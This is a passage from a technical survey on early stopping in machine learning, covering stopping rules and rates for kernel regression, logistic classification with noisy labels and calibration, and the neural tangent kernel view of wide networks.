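A smoother target needs less training because more of it lies in directions the model fits quickly. For a given $r$, faster eigenvalue decay means more training is needed, because the model has fitted noise in fewer directions by any given time. With $a = 4$ and $r = 1/2$, for instance, the best stopping time grows as $n^{4/5}$.

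Stopping where the squared bias equals the variance doesn't necessarily minimise their sum, but the risk there is at most twice the lowest risk on the path. Averyanov and Celisse (2020) show this with a short argument in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*. Before the crossing point, the squared bias is at least as large as it is at the crossing, and afterwards the variance is at least as large as its value there. Since the two terms are equal at the crossing, the risk anywhere on the path is at least half the risk at that point.

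The end of the stopping window can grow much faster than the best time. For the Sobolev kernel with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance reaches a tolerance of 0.02 when $\sqrt{t}/n \approx 0.02$. This happens at about $t = 400$ with a thousand examples and $t = 400$ million with a million. The end of the window grows as $n^2$ whatever the target's smoothness, while the best time grows as $n^{2/3}$ or more slowly.

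Someone who wants the lowest possible risk has less room for error in the stopping time, though being off by a constant factor still does little harm. Training for four times the best time only doubles the variance when $a = 2$. In a simulation with 500 examples, *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) reports that the average width of its confidence bands rose from 0.140 at the best time to 0.180 at four times the best time. An error factor that grows with $n$ is more serious. Liu and Cheng proved in 2018 that kernel gradient descent can achieve the best possible rate for hypothesis tests only if the number of iterations has the right order, and they derived a similar result for estimation.

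### The first general rates

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, proved rates of this type for general kernels and randomly drawn inputs. They compared two gradient-descent paths that start at zero, a sample path that minimises the error on the training examples and a population path that minimises the true expected error, which no learner can compute. The population path converges to the target, while the sample path usually converges to an overfitted function. The paths are close at first and then separate, so early stopping keeps the sample path near the population path.

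With constant step sizes, Yao and colleagues' rule stops after about $n^{1/(2r+2)}$ steps, and with high probability the excess risk is at most of order $n^{-r/(r+1)}$. For $r = 1/2$ and a thousand examples, this means about 10 steps and a bound of order 0.1, compared with a time of 100 and a risk of 0.01 in the table. They called their own rates suboptimal. The gap arises partly because their bound does not use the eigenvalue decay, but even without that information, the best possible rate is $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$, or about 0.03 here.

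They also allowed step sizes that shrink during training, in proportion to $(t+1)^{-\theta}$ at step $t$. With $\theta = 1/2$, the best stopping time is 100 steps instead of 10. The sum of the step sizes up to that point still grows with $n$ at the same rate, so theorists measure training by that sum rather than by the number of steps.

A rule of this kind cannot be used directly because it depends on the smoothness $r$ of the target, which is unknown. *Optimal Confidence Band* still lists this as a limitation of kernel gradient flow and leaves a data-driven choice of the stopping time to future work.

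### A stopping rule from the kernel's eigenvalues

In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu give a rule that needs neither $r$ nor held-out data. It works as follows.

1. Compute the eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \hat\lambda_n$ of the matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)/n$.
2. Choose step sizes that never increase, never exceed 1 or $1/\hat\lambda_1$, and have a sum that grows without limit. Let $t$ be the sum so far.
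3. At each step, calculate the local empirical Rademacher complexity at $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{t}$:

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(\varepsilon) = \left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min(\hat\lambda_i, \varepsilon^2)\right]^{1/2}.$$

4. Stop at the last step before $\hat{\mathcal R}(1/\sqrt t)$ exceeds $1/(2e\sigma t)$.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The local version considers only functions of size at most $\varepsilon$, and the formula gives its value up to a constant factor. Squaring both sides of the stopping inequality and multiplying by $\sigma^2 t$ turns it into

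$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(\hat\lambda_i t, 1) > \frac{1}{4e^2t}.$$

The sum on the left counts the directions that the model has fitted by time $t$, including those it has only partly fitted, so the left side approximates the variance. The right side is a constant times $1/t$, as is the bound on the squared bias for $r = 1/2$. The rule therefore makes the same trade-off as the heuristic calculation, but with eigenvalues computed from the actual inputs.

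For example, with the kernel $\min(x,x')$, 100 equally spaced inputs, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a step size of 0.25, the two sides are 0.0124 and 0.0135 after 10 steps ($t = 2.5$). After 11 steps they are 0.0126 and 0.0123, so the rule stops at step 10.

For the target $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$, which Raskutti and colleagues use in their simulations, the bias and variance formulas give an average excess risk of about 0.033 at step 10 and a minimum of about 0.020 near step 90. The rule's constants are therefore cautious in this case, although the oracle time also varies a lot with the noise. In the one data set they plot for this setting, the error was lowest around step 20 or earlier.

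The guarantee holds with high probability. Up to the stopping time, the in-sample excess risk is at most $4/(et)$. At the stopping time, it is at most 12 times the square of a critical radius, the smallest $\varepsilon$ with $\hat{\mathcal R}(\varepsilon) \le \varepsilon^2/(2e\sigma)$. Afterwards, the average excess risk is at least a quarter of the estimated variance, so it must eventually become large. A similar upper bound holds for new inputs. For kernels with eigenvalue decay $a$, this bound gives the rate $(\sigma^2/n)^{a/(a+1)}$, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor over the whole class. For a kernel with only $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, the rate is $\sigma^2m/n$.

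The rule requires the noise level $\sigma$, which is rarely known in advance. In their simulations, Raskutti and colleagues estimated it from the data. They tested several sample sizes between 10 and 300, averaging over 10,000 draws of the noise for each. With more than 50 examples, their rule had lower error than choosing the stopping time using either a held-out half of the data or Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which is computed from the training residuals and $\sigma$. They cautioned that these alternatives may perform better when the target does not suit the kernel.

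The target's size matters too. The guarantee assumes that the target's total squared weight is at most 1. Averyanov and Celisse consider needing such a bound the rule's main drawback. If the true weights are ten times larger than assumed, the bias can be a hundred times larger, and the rule stops too soon.

The rule depends on the inputs, the kernel, the step sizes and $\sigma$. It uses the labels only if $\sigma$ is estimated from them, so it gives the same stopping time for an easy target as for a hard one. For a Sobolev target with $r = 2$, it would train for a time of order $n^{2/3}$, when $n^{2/9}$ would be better. With a thousand examples, ignoring constants, the excess risk would be about 0.01 instead of 0.002.

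### The discrepancy principle

The discrepancy principle, an older idea from inverse problems, does use the labels. It stops training when the mean squared training error first falls to about $\sigma^2$, the error that even a perfect model would have because of noise in the labels. Any further reduction must come at least partly from fitting noise. The rule requires an estimate of $\sigma$ but no bound on the target's weights.

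In the 100-direction example, the average training error is

$$1.005\,e^{-2t} + 0.495\,e^{-0.02t},$$

which reaches the noise variance of 0.5 at about $t = 1.9$. The excess risk there is 0.027, compared with 0.006 at the best time. The principle stops too early because the model has already fitted a little noise, which lowers the training error before the model has learned all the signal.

Chance variation in the noise has a larger effect. With 100 examples and Gaussian noise of variance 0.5, the average squared noise varies across training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If it is 0.43, the training error reaches 0.5 at about $t = 1.2$, where the excess risk is close to 0.09. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is still 0.022, far above the lowest excess risk of 0.0005.

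Averyanov and Celisse measure this added risk for gradient descent and kernel ridge regression. For a kernel with $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, they apply the principle only to the $m$ directions the model can fit, with a threshold of $m\sigma^2/n$. The excess risk is then at most a constant times the risk at an ideal version of the stopping time, plus a term of order $\sqrt m\,\sigma^2/n$. When $m$ is small, the extra term does not affect the rate. When all $n$ eigenvalues are positive, it becomes $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$. With a thousand examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is about 0.03, three times the Sobolev risk in the table.

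Their remedy is to weight the squared residual in each direction by a power of its eigenvalue. This reduces the influence of the many weak directions, which contribute most of the random variation and little information about the signal. With suitable weights, the modified rule attains the best possible rate for Sobolev kernels. They assume $\sigma$ is known in the theory but estimate it in the experiments.

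No stopping rule based only on training so far can guarantee the oracle's performance for every target. Averyanov and Celisse point out that the bias may stay level for a long time and then drop suddenly. A learner who stops during the level period cannot foresee the later improvement.

### Units of time

Some results appear to disagree about the best stopping time only because they scale the loss differently. The formulas above average the training loss over the examples. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) sums it, so the predictions on the training inputs are $(I-e^{-tK})y$, where $K$ has entries $k(x_i,x_j)$ without the division by $n$. Summing multiplies every fitting speed by $n$, so every stopping time is divided by $n$. The best time in the Sobolev example changes from $n^{2/3}$ to $n^{-1/3}$, which falls as $n$ grows.

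Using a summed loss need not change the number of gradient steps, because it requires step sizes $n$ times smaller. A claim that more data lengthens or shortens the best training time therefore means little without a unit of time.

### Random inputs without strong directions

Other disagreements come from the spectrum. In Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, the inputs are random and have no preferred direction, and neither do the true weights. (Advani and Saxe published a later version with Sompolinsky in 2020.) The test inputs are new, so errors in every direction count equally. Up to constants, a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes

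$$\sigma_w^2e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda t})^2$$

to the excess risk, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the true weights and training starts from zero. The best time for that direction alone is $\lambda^{-1}\ln(1+\lambda\sigma_w^2/\sigma^2)$.

When the number of examples differs clearly from the number of weights, the nonzero eigenvalues lie in a limited range away from zero, so all directions have similar best stopping times. Advani and Saxe find that the best overall stopping time then grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio $\sigma_w^2/\sigma^2$. In the Sobolev problem, by contrast, cleaner labels let the model learn ever slower directions, so the best stopping time grows as a power of $1/\sigma^2$.

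In this model, training too long does the most damage when the number of examples equals the number of weights, so the damage does not fall steadily as data are added. At that point some eigenvalues are close to zero, and overtraining produces large errors in the corresponding weights. These errors carry over into predictions because the test inputs vary equally in all directions.

### Model dimension

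Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, study how the best stopping time depends on the number of weights, $d$. They use linear regression on Gaussian features and average the loss over examples. The relationship depends on whether the model has more features than the labels require.

In their "over-informative" setting, the labels depend on $p$ combinations of the model's $d$ features, with $p \le d$. The best time is of order $n/(n+d)$, up to logarithmic factors, so it rises with the number of examples and falls with the number of weights. When $n$ is much smaller than $d$, the feature vectors are nearly orthogonal and have squared length close to $d$, so all the nonzero eigenvalues are about $d/n$. The one-direction formula then gives

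$$t^* \approx \frac nd\ln\left(1+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the total squared size of the true weights. With a thousand examples, ten thousand weights and equal signal and noise, this is about 0.07. Doubling $n$ doubles it, and doubling $d$ halves it.

The model learns signal and noise at the same speed, $d/n$, so more data slows both equally. The growth of the best stopping time with $n$ therefore does not improve the separation of signal from noise. At the best time, the model has fitted the same fraction of each direction for every $n$, as in the earlier example with equal eigenvalues.

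In the "under-informative" setting, the labels depend on $p$ features, and the model has access only to $d$ combinations of them, with $d \le p$. The rest of the signal acts as extra noise. If $p$ is sufficiently large compared with $n$ and $d$, the best time is within a factor of two of

$$\frac{n\|\theta\|^2}{p\sigma^2+(p-d)\|\theta\|^2}.$$

This expression rises with $n$, and also with $d$, because a larger model misses less of the signal and the missed signal acts as noise. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the best time rises with $d$. Under its conditions, changing $d$ can raise the expression by at most 12.5%, while the upper bound on the best time is four times the lower bound.

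Experiments by Shen and colleagues support the predicted change of direction. They trained two-layer networks on artificial data with 20 features, 10 of them informative, and 20% label noise. The best stopping time rose with network width up to about 10 and then fell. On three image datasets, also with 20% label noise, it fell as networks became wider and rose with the number of examples. Throughout, they defined the best stopping time as the first minimum of the smoothed test error, so a later, lower minimum would not count.

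### When the best time does not depend on the amount of data

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, obtain a best time that depends on neither the number of examples $n$ nor the number of features $N$. Their eigenvalues follow a power law $j^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, and the labels have no noise. Instead, the training procedure adds random noise to the weights at every moment, with a strength proportional to $1/\beta$. For strong noise, they find

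$$t^* = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{a-1}{a}.$$

With $a = 3/2$ and $\beta = 10$, the best stopping time is about 1.7, whether there are a hundred examples or a million. More data still lowers the error at that time.

Kramp and colleagues sum the loss over examples, so the bias depends on $nt$ and falls as $(nt)^{-(a-1)/a}$. The training noise adds variance of order $(nt)^{1/a}/(\beta n)$. The two balance when $nt$ is proportional to $\beta n$, so the sample size $n$ cancels and the best stopping time $t$ is proportional to $\beta$. If the loss were averaged instead, with the same physical training noise, the best time would be proportional to $n$.

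The formula is an approximation that ignores how randomness in the training data slows learning. In simulations with 100 examples and 100 features, the best stopping time followed the predicted dependence on $\beta$. Those simulations did not vary the number of examples or features, so they do not test whether the best stopping time is independent of these numbers. Kramp and colleagues find that stronger weight decay limits the later rise in test error but has little effect on when that error is lowest.

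The sample size $n$ can cancel even without training noise. Kramp and colleagues assume that the true weights have the same average size in every direction, and this assumption leads to a similar result with ordinary label noise. As the comparison with ridge regression showed, the best penalty for such weights is $\sigma^2/(nc)$, where $c$ is their average squared size. The matching training time is $nc/\sigma^2$ with an averaged loss and $c/\sigma^2$ with a summed one, so $n$ again cancels in the units that Kramp and colleagues use. For the Sobolev targets, whose weights must shrink in the weaker directions, the best time in those units falls as $n$ grows.

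## Classification with the logistic loss

In overparameterised classification, the weights usually keep growing under the logistic loss because larger weights keep lowering it, whereas with the squared loss they settle at finite values. A model trained with the logistic loss for long enough assigns a probability close to 1 to nearly every class it predicts, including the wrong ones. Training too long can also change the direction of the weights for the worse, which changes some of the predicted classes.

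### Why the weights keep growing

Let each label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $x^\top w$, predicts the class from the score's sign, and assigns class $+1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-x^\top w})$. The logistic loss on an example is

$$\ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = y\,x^\top w.$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the predicted class is correct. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed label, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

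Training data are linearly separable if some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss, and doubling them again lowers the losses further. The training loss therefore approaches zero, but no finite weights attain it. Overparameterised linear models are in this position whatever the labels are. If the $n$ input vectors are linearly independent, some $w$ solves $Xw = y$ exactly, and so gets every sign right. (In classification, interpolation means getting every training label right.)

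Although the weights grow without limit, their direction converges. Once the margins are large, the loss on each example is close to $e^{-m}$, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. Gradient descent gradually turns towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length:

$$\tilde w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i x_i^\top w.$$

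This is the maximum-margin separator. Soudry and colleagues proved the convergence in 2018.

### Same classes, worse probabilities

Suppose a grower wants to predict whether a plot will meet a yield target. Plots meet it 80% of the time with seed from supplier A and 20% of the time with seed from supplier B. The input is $x = 1$ for A and $x = -1$ for B, and the model has a single weight $w$. The training data are two harvests, one from a plot with seed A that met the target and one from a plot with seed B that missed it.

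Both examples have margin $w$, so gradient flow from zero follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w + e^{w} = t + 1.$$

In the table, logistic risk is the expected logistic loss on a new plot, and zero-one error is the share of new plots the model misclassifies.

| Time $t$ | Weight $w$ | Predicted chance for A | Training loss | Logistic risk | Zero-one error |
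|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 4.4 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.223 | 0.500 | 20% |
| 22 | 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.649 | 20% |
| 152 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.007 | 20% |
| 22,035 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 2.000 | 20% |

As soon as training starts, the model predicts success for A and failure for B. These predictions never change, so its error stays at 20%, the lowest possible. But its probabilities are right only near $t = 4.4$. By the last row, the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to an outcome that happens one time in five.

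The stopping window therefore depends on the measure of error. With a tolerance of 0.01, the window for logistic risk runs from about $t = 2.9$ to $t = 6.5$, while the window for zero-one error starts immediately and has no end.

Logistic risk grows without bound here, but slowly, because the weight grows roughly as $\ln t$ and each extra unit of weight adds about 0.2 to the risk. The example has only one weight, so it shows the damage from a growing weight but cannot show the damage from a wrong direction.

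### A model with many directions

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study both kinds. (Their comparison of gradient descent with ridge regression is a separate paper.) The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ with a finite sum. The labels follow a logistic model with true weights $w^*$:

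$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y\,x^\top w^*}}.$$

The true score $x^\top w^*$ has variance $\sum_i \lambda_i (w_i^*)^2$, where $w_i^*$ is the true weight along the $i$-th eigenvector. If this variance stays bounded, even the true weights misclassify a constant fraction of new examples. The training data are still almost surely separable if at least $n$ directions have positive eigenvalues, so some weight vector classifies every training example correctly.

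Besides logistic risk and zero-one error, Wu and colleagues measure calibration error, the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. The three are linked:

$$\text{excess zero-one error} \le 2\sqrt{\text{calibration error}} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess logistic risk}}.$$

An excess logistic risk of 0.02, for example, guarantees an excess zero-one error of at most 0.2. However, a small excess zero-one error does not guarantee a small excess logistic risk, as the grower's table shows.

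### When to stop

Training stops at the first step where the model's training loss is no higher than that of a fixed set of weights $u$, built from the true weights $w^*$. With $u = w^*$, this resembles the discrepancy principle in regression, which stops at the training error of a perfect model. In the grower's example, the true weight of 1.39 has a training loss of 0.223, so the rule stops training when the learned weight reaches its true value.

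To see why the condition works in general, let $w_t$ be the weights at training time $t$ and $\hat L$ the training loss. For small enough steps and any $u$,

$$\frac{\|w_t-u\|^2}{2t} + \hat L(w_t) \le \hat L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2t}.$$

While the training loss is above that of $u$, this inequality implies $\|w_t - u\| \le \|u\|$, so the norm of $w_t$ is at most twice that of $u$. The final step adds at most 1 to the distance from $u$. The stopped model therefore fits the training data at least as well as $u$, with weights of similar size. For weights of limited size, training loss reliably estimates logistic risk, and standard concentration arguments turn this into a bound.

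Wu and colleagues prove two such bounds. The first takes $u = w^*_{(k)}$, which keeps only the $k$ directions that contribute most to the variance of the true score. Let $V_k$ be the variance from the directions left out, and $S$ the sum of all the eigenvalues. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{excess logistic risk} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\max\left(1,\ S\,\|w^*_{(k)}\|^2\right)}{n}} + V_k.$$

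The square-root term is the error from learning the $k$ directions from $n$ examples, and $V_k$ is the error from ignoring the rest. Both go to zero if $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$. So for every problem in the model, including those where $w^*$ has infinite length, some stopping time gives a logistic risk, probabilities and classes that all approach the best possible. This is the bias-dominated bound, because stopping so early tends to leave more signal unlearned than noise fitted.

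The second, variance-dominated bound requires $w^*$ to have finite length. It uses $u = w^*$, which means stopping later, and for any $k$ it gives

$$\text{excess logistic risk} \lesssim \|w^*\|\left(\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{n}}\right),$$

plus a term of order $1/n$, again up to logarithms. Here $k$ is only a device for calculating the bound and does not affect when training stops.

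Suppose the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-a}$ and the contributions to the score's variance fall as $i^{-b}$, with both exponents above 1. The first bound then gives a rate of $n^{-(b-1)/(a+b-1)}$ when $b \le a+1$ and $n^{-1/2}$ when $b > a+1$. In the latter case the second bound also applies and gives $n^{-a/(a+1)}$. For $a = 2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the results are:

| Signal | First bound | Second bound | At a million examples |
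|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 2$, spread over many directions | $n^{-1/3}$ | does not apply | 0.01 |
| $b = 4$, concentrated in strong directions | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.001 and 0.0001 |

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu obtained the same exponent, $a/(a+1)$, for kernel regression. But Wu and colleagues caution that neither bound captures the true trade-off between bias and variance. The exact formulas from linear regression do not carry over, because the curvature of the logistic loss changes with the weights.

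### Two failures at convergence

Without early stopping, the logistic risk in this model goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Wu and colleagues prove both results for any weights that grow without bound while their direction converges, as long as the scores in the limiting direction vary between inputs.

The reason is the same as in the grower's example. Many inputs have a true probability well away from 0 and 1, and almost all of them have a nonzero score in the limiting direction. As the weights grow, the predicted probabilities for these inputs go to 0 or 1. More data does not help while the model remains overparameterised, because this happens however good the limiting direction is, even if it is the direction of $w^*$.

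This result requires label noise. If the population is separable, the true labels are certain, so the model's growing confidence is appropriate. Wu and colleagues review earlier work on that case, which bounds the logistic risk of gradient descent without showing any benefit from stopping early.

### How many examples interpolation needs

Rescaling the weights could repair much of this damage, so the zero-one error, which ignores the length of the weights, is a fairer test of the final direction. Wu and colleagues compare early stopping with every linear classifier that gets all the training labels right, including the maximum-margin separator.

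Their lower bound applies when the signal lies in $k$ directions, with $n$ at least a constant times $k\ln k$; the variance of the true score lies between two positive constants; and the number of input directions, $d$, is of order $n\ln n$. According to the theorem, every interpolating classifier then has excess zero-one error of at least order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. However, the last step of the proof seems to support only $1/\ln n$, because it treats $1-1/\sqrt{1+x}$ as being of order $\sqrt{x}$ for small $x$, when it is close to $x/2$.

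The weaker bound still implies that interpolation needs exponentially many examples. Halving $1/\ln n$ requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million. For early stopping, the second bound with $a = 2$ gives an excess logistic risk of order $n^{-2/3}$, and so an excess zero-one error of at most order $n^{-1/3}$. Halving $n^{-1/3}$ requires only eight times as many examples.

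The comparison is between problems whose dimension grows with the training set, so it does not mean that a fixed problem with 10,000 features needs exponentially many examples. With enough data, noisy labels in such a problem would no longer be linearly separable, so no linear classifier could interpolate them.

*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, from August 2026, proves the $1/\ln n$ bound for a related model without requiring a sparse signal. The argument is clearest after rescaling the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction:

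1. Rotate the inputs so that the true weights lie in the first $k$ directions. The other $d-k$ are nuisance directions, which carry no information about the label.
2. Because the labels are noisy and $k$ is small compared with $n$, any classifier that uses only the first $k$ directions gets a constant fraction of the training examples clearly wrong.
3. An interpolating classifier must correct all of those examples using nuisance directions. Nuisance weights of length 1 can give them all a margin of at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the nuisance weights must be at least about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times as long as the signal weights.
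4. The classifier therefore points away from the true weights by an angle $\theta$ of at least about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The excess zero-one error is at least of order $1-\cos\theta$, or about $n/d$.

The lower bound on the excess error is $1/\ln n$ when $d = n\ln n$. If $d$ is a large constant multiple of $n$, the excess error stays above a constant however much data there is. If $d = n^2$, the bound is $1/n$, which is too small to separate interpolation from early stopping. With so many nuisance directions, fitting the noisy examples takes only a small change in the classifier's direction, and benign overfitting becomes possible in this setting.

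Both lower bounds hold even for the best interpolating classifier, so the classifier that gradient descent approaches could be much worse. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the maximum-margin separator has a constant excess error in their setting, especially when the eigenvalues fall quickly.

They also ran a simulation with $d = 2{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$. The eigenvalues were $i^{-2}$, the first 100 true weights were 1, and the rest were 0. Even the true weights misclassify about 29% of new examples. Along the training path, both the logistic risk and the zero-one error came close to their minimum values and then rose as the model began to interpolate. The simulation illustrates this pattern but doesn't test the lower bound, which requires $d$ to be at least a large constant times $n\ln n$. Here $n\ln n$ alone is about 6,900.

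### Comparison with a penalty

Adding a penalty of $\alpha/2$ times the sum of the squared weights gives the logistic loss a finite minimiser, $u_\alpha$. Wu and colleagues compare it with gradient descent stopped at time $t = 1/\alpha$, the same pairing as for ridge regression. For every $t$, and for any smooth convex loss,

$$\|w_t - u_\alpha\| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|w_t\|.$$

The stopped weights are therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised ones, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. This relationship is much looser than the one for squared loss. Two classifiers 45 degrees apart can disagree on a quarter of inputs if the inputs vary equally in every direction. Still, the limit on length is enough to extend both of Wu and colleagues' risk bounds to the penalised model.

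The link can become much tighter late in training. On separable data, the weights on both paths grow without limit, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. If the examples that determine the margin span all the training inputs, then for each late stopping time some penalty gives almost the same weights, and the distance between the two sets of weights goes to zero as training continues. Without that condition, the distance can grow without limit. Wu and colleagues give an example with two data points in which it grows at least as fast as $\ln\ln\|w_t\|$, although this lower bound grows extremely slowly.

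### The best possible rate for Gaussian mixtures

The bounds of Wu and colleagues show that early stopping works, but they don't rule out a better method. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* settles this question for a different model, in which each input comes from one of two Gaussian clouds with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The label indicates which cloud the input came from, but a random fraction $p < 1/2$ of the labels are flipped.

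The best classifier is linear, with weights $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Because some labels are flipped, no input has a true class probability below $p$ or above $1-p$, whereas a logistic model's probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. The logistic model is therefore wrong for this data whenever $p > 0$. The weights that minimise the logistic risk are at most twice as long as $w^*$ and point in the same direction, so the predicted classes can be optimal even though the probabilities are not.

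The rule is to stop at the first step where the weights are at least four times as long as $w^*$. By then, the training loss must be no higher than that of the best logistic weights. If it were higher, the inequality behind Wu and colleagues' stopping condition would keep the model's weights less than twice as long as those best weights, and so less than four times as long as $w^*$.

The excess zero-one error at this time is of order $n^{-a/(a+1)}$ when the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ fall as $i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, and of order $(\ln n)/n$ when they fall exponentially. These rates are minimax optimal, meaning that for any other learning method, linear or not, there are centres $\mu$ for which its error shrinks no faster.

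With $a = 2$, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, compared with the $n^{-1/3}$ that follows from Wu and colleagues' result for their own model. Much of the improvement comes from avoiding the square root in the step from logistic risk to zero-one error. If a classifier is off by a small angle $\theta$, it disagrees with the best one on a fraction of inputs proportional to $\theta$. These inputs lie near the boundary, where the two classes are almost equally likely, so each disagreement raises the probability of error by only about $\theta$ on average. The excess zero-one error is therefore of order $\theta^2$, the same order as the excess logistic risk.

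The optimality result requires eigenvalues that fall quickly and without large gaps. More precisely, for every small threshold $\eta$, the eigenvalues below $\eta$ must sum to at most a constant times $\eta$ times the number of eigenvalues above $\eta$. This rules out spectra with a few strong directions and a huge number of equal weak ones, such as the spectrum in the regression problem where no stopping time works well. The rates do not improve when the signal is concentrated in the strongest directions, whereas those in the regression theory do.

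In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 features and a tenth of the labels flipped, the zero-one error fell and then rose as training approached interpolation, for both power-law and exponential eigenvalues. The error at the theoretical stopping time closely followed the predicted rates as the sample size varied.

### What a practitioner can use

These are all oracle stopping times, because they depend on the true weights. Wu and colleagues' rule uses the training loss of those weights or of a truncated version of them, and the mixture rule uses their length. The theorems don't show how to choose the time from data with a comparable guarantee. The data-based rules for regression are difficult to extend because the training loss and the test error measure the same thing in regression, whereas a classifier meant to predict classes accurately is trained on the logistic loss but judged by the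 zero-one error.

A held-out validation set raises the same issue, since the learner must decide what to measure on it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the logistic risk into calibration error, which the best possible correction of the model's probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. Calibration here requires only that, of all the inputs given an 80% chance of being positive, 80% turn out positive, which is a weaker condition than the one Wu and colleagues use. In the grower's table, refinement error stays at 0.500 once training starts, and the later rise in risk is entirely calibration error.

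When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10, the two parts of the validation loss reached their minima at different times, so stopping when the total was lowest minimised neither. They propose stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the probabilities afterwards. To estimate refinement error, they apply temperature scaling after each pass through the data. This multiplies all the model's log-probabilities by a single number, chosen to minimise the validation loss, and then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. The predicted classes stay the same. At $t = 152$ in the grower's example, multiplying the score by 0.28 would restore the correct 80%.

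Across several architectures and kinds of data, this procedure gave a lower test loss than stopping on the uncorrected validation loss. The problem it addresses is most common when a model sees the same examples many times. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass are often well calibrated but tend to lose calibration during fine-tuning.

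## Wide neural networks trained on noisy labels

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the formulas for linear and kernel regression do not apply to it directly. But if the network is wide enough, gradient descent can fit the training data while changing each weight very little, and the network is almost linear over such small changes. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers used this approximation to prove that early-stopped networks can learn from noisy labels. Later work has improved the rates and extended them to deeper networks.

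### A wide network is almost linear in its weights

Consider a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units:

$$f_W(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j^\top x).$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed activation function $\phi$, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The signs $a_j = \pm1$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weight vectors $w_j$, which start at random values of order 1. Near the starting weights $W_0$,

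$$f_W(x) \approx f_{W_0}(x) + \langle \nabla f_{W_0}(x),\, W - W_0\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features, the entries of the gradient at the start of training, stay fixed throughout. Its kernel, $k(x,x') = \langle\nabla f_{W_0}(x), \nabla f_{W_0}(x')\rangle$, is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018.

Width helps because small changes to many hidden units add up. With $m$ hidden units, the gradient for each is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so if every unit moves by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by order 1. For a smooth $\phi$, the linear approximation is off by about $(1/\sqrt m)^3$ per unit, or at most about $1/\sqrt m$ in total. With 10,000 hidden units, each moves by about 0.01 and the approximation error is at most about 0.01, ignoring constants.

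The combined distance that all the weights move is still of order 1 at any width. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a similar pattern in hidden-unit activations. As networks become wider, the change in each unit's activation shrinks towards zero, but the combined size of the changes does not.

The eigen-direction argument now applies to the network. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix whose $i$-th row is the gradient of the prediction for training example $i$. If the loss is summed over examples, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the vector of training residuals by approximately $I - \eta JJ^\top$. Along a direction where $J$ has singular value $s$, each step multiplies the residual by $1-\eta s^2$. After $\tau$ steps, the network has fitted a fraction of about $1-e^{-s^2\eta\tau}$ of the initial residual in that direction, which is the spectral filter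 of linear regression with $\lambda = s^2$.

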